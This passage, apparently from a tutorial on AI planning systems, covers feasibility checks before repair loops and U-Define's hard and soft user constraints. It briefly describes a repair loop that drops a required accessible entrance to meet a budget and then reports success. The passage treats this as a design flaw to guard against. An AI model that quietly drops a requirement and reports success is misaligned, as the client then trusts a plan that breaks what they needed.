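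### Testing feasibility before the loop starts

Without a feasibility test, a filter can't distinguish an impossible request from a difficult one. Ten tries will all fail if no valid plan exists, but they will also all fail about 60% of the time if each has an independent 5% chance of passing. In both cases, the filter runs to its limit and can report only that it found nothing.

A repair loop has the same problem. Suppose the library's essential jobs cost at least $56,000 and the budget is $50,000. The checker reports that the plan is $6,000 over, so the model removes the accessible entrance. The checker then reports a missing job, the model puts it back, and the plan is over budget again. This can repeat until the loop reaches its limit on rounds. The result is worse if the developer never wrote a check for essential jobs, because the loop then delivers a plan without the entrance and reports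 success.

A simple calculation can find this conflict before the model writes anything:

```
lowest_cost = sum of the cheapest quote for each essential job
if lowest_cost > 50000:
    stop and report the shortfall
```

Passing this test doesn't prove that the request is feasible, since the jobs might still conflict in the schedule. A solver could determine whether it is feasible, given all the rules and enough time. If the request can't be written as formulas, a system that runs out of tries should report that it found no valid plan, not that none exists.

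### Letting people mark what is hard

Once the system finds a conflict, someone has to decide which constraint to relax. Lee and colleagues built U-Define to let users make that decision. Users write constraints in ordinary language and mark each one as hard or soft. A language model translates the hard constraints into a formal language, and a program checks the plan against them. A model also judges the plan against the soft constraints. The user then sees which constraints the plan breaks and can relax or tighten them.

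Earlier research found that a system with only hard constraints was too rigid. Numerical weights didn't solve the problem, because users didn't know which number to choose or how strictly the system would apply it. Developers face a similar difficulty choosing λ for a penalty term.

Lee and colleagues tested U-Define with general users and with experts. Participants rated the system as more useful, better performing and more satisfying when they could mark constraints as hard or soft, and this option didn't make it less usable. They considered hard rules especially important for a reliable plan. These ratings don't measure how often the final plans met the hard constraints.

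If the library client marks the $50,000 cap as hard and the early finish as soft, the system can delay the work to save money. If the client marks both the cap and the accessible entrance as hard, and no plan can meet both, the system has to ask the client which one to change.
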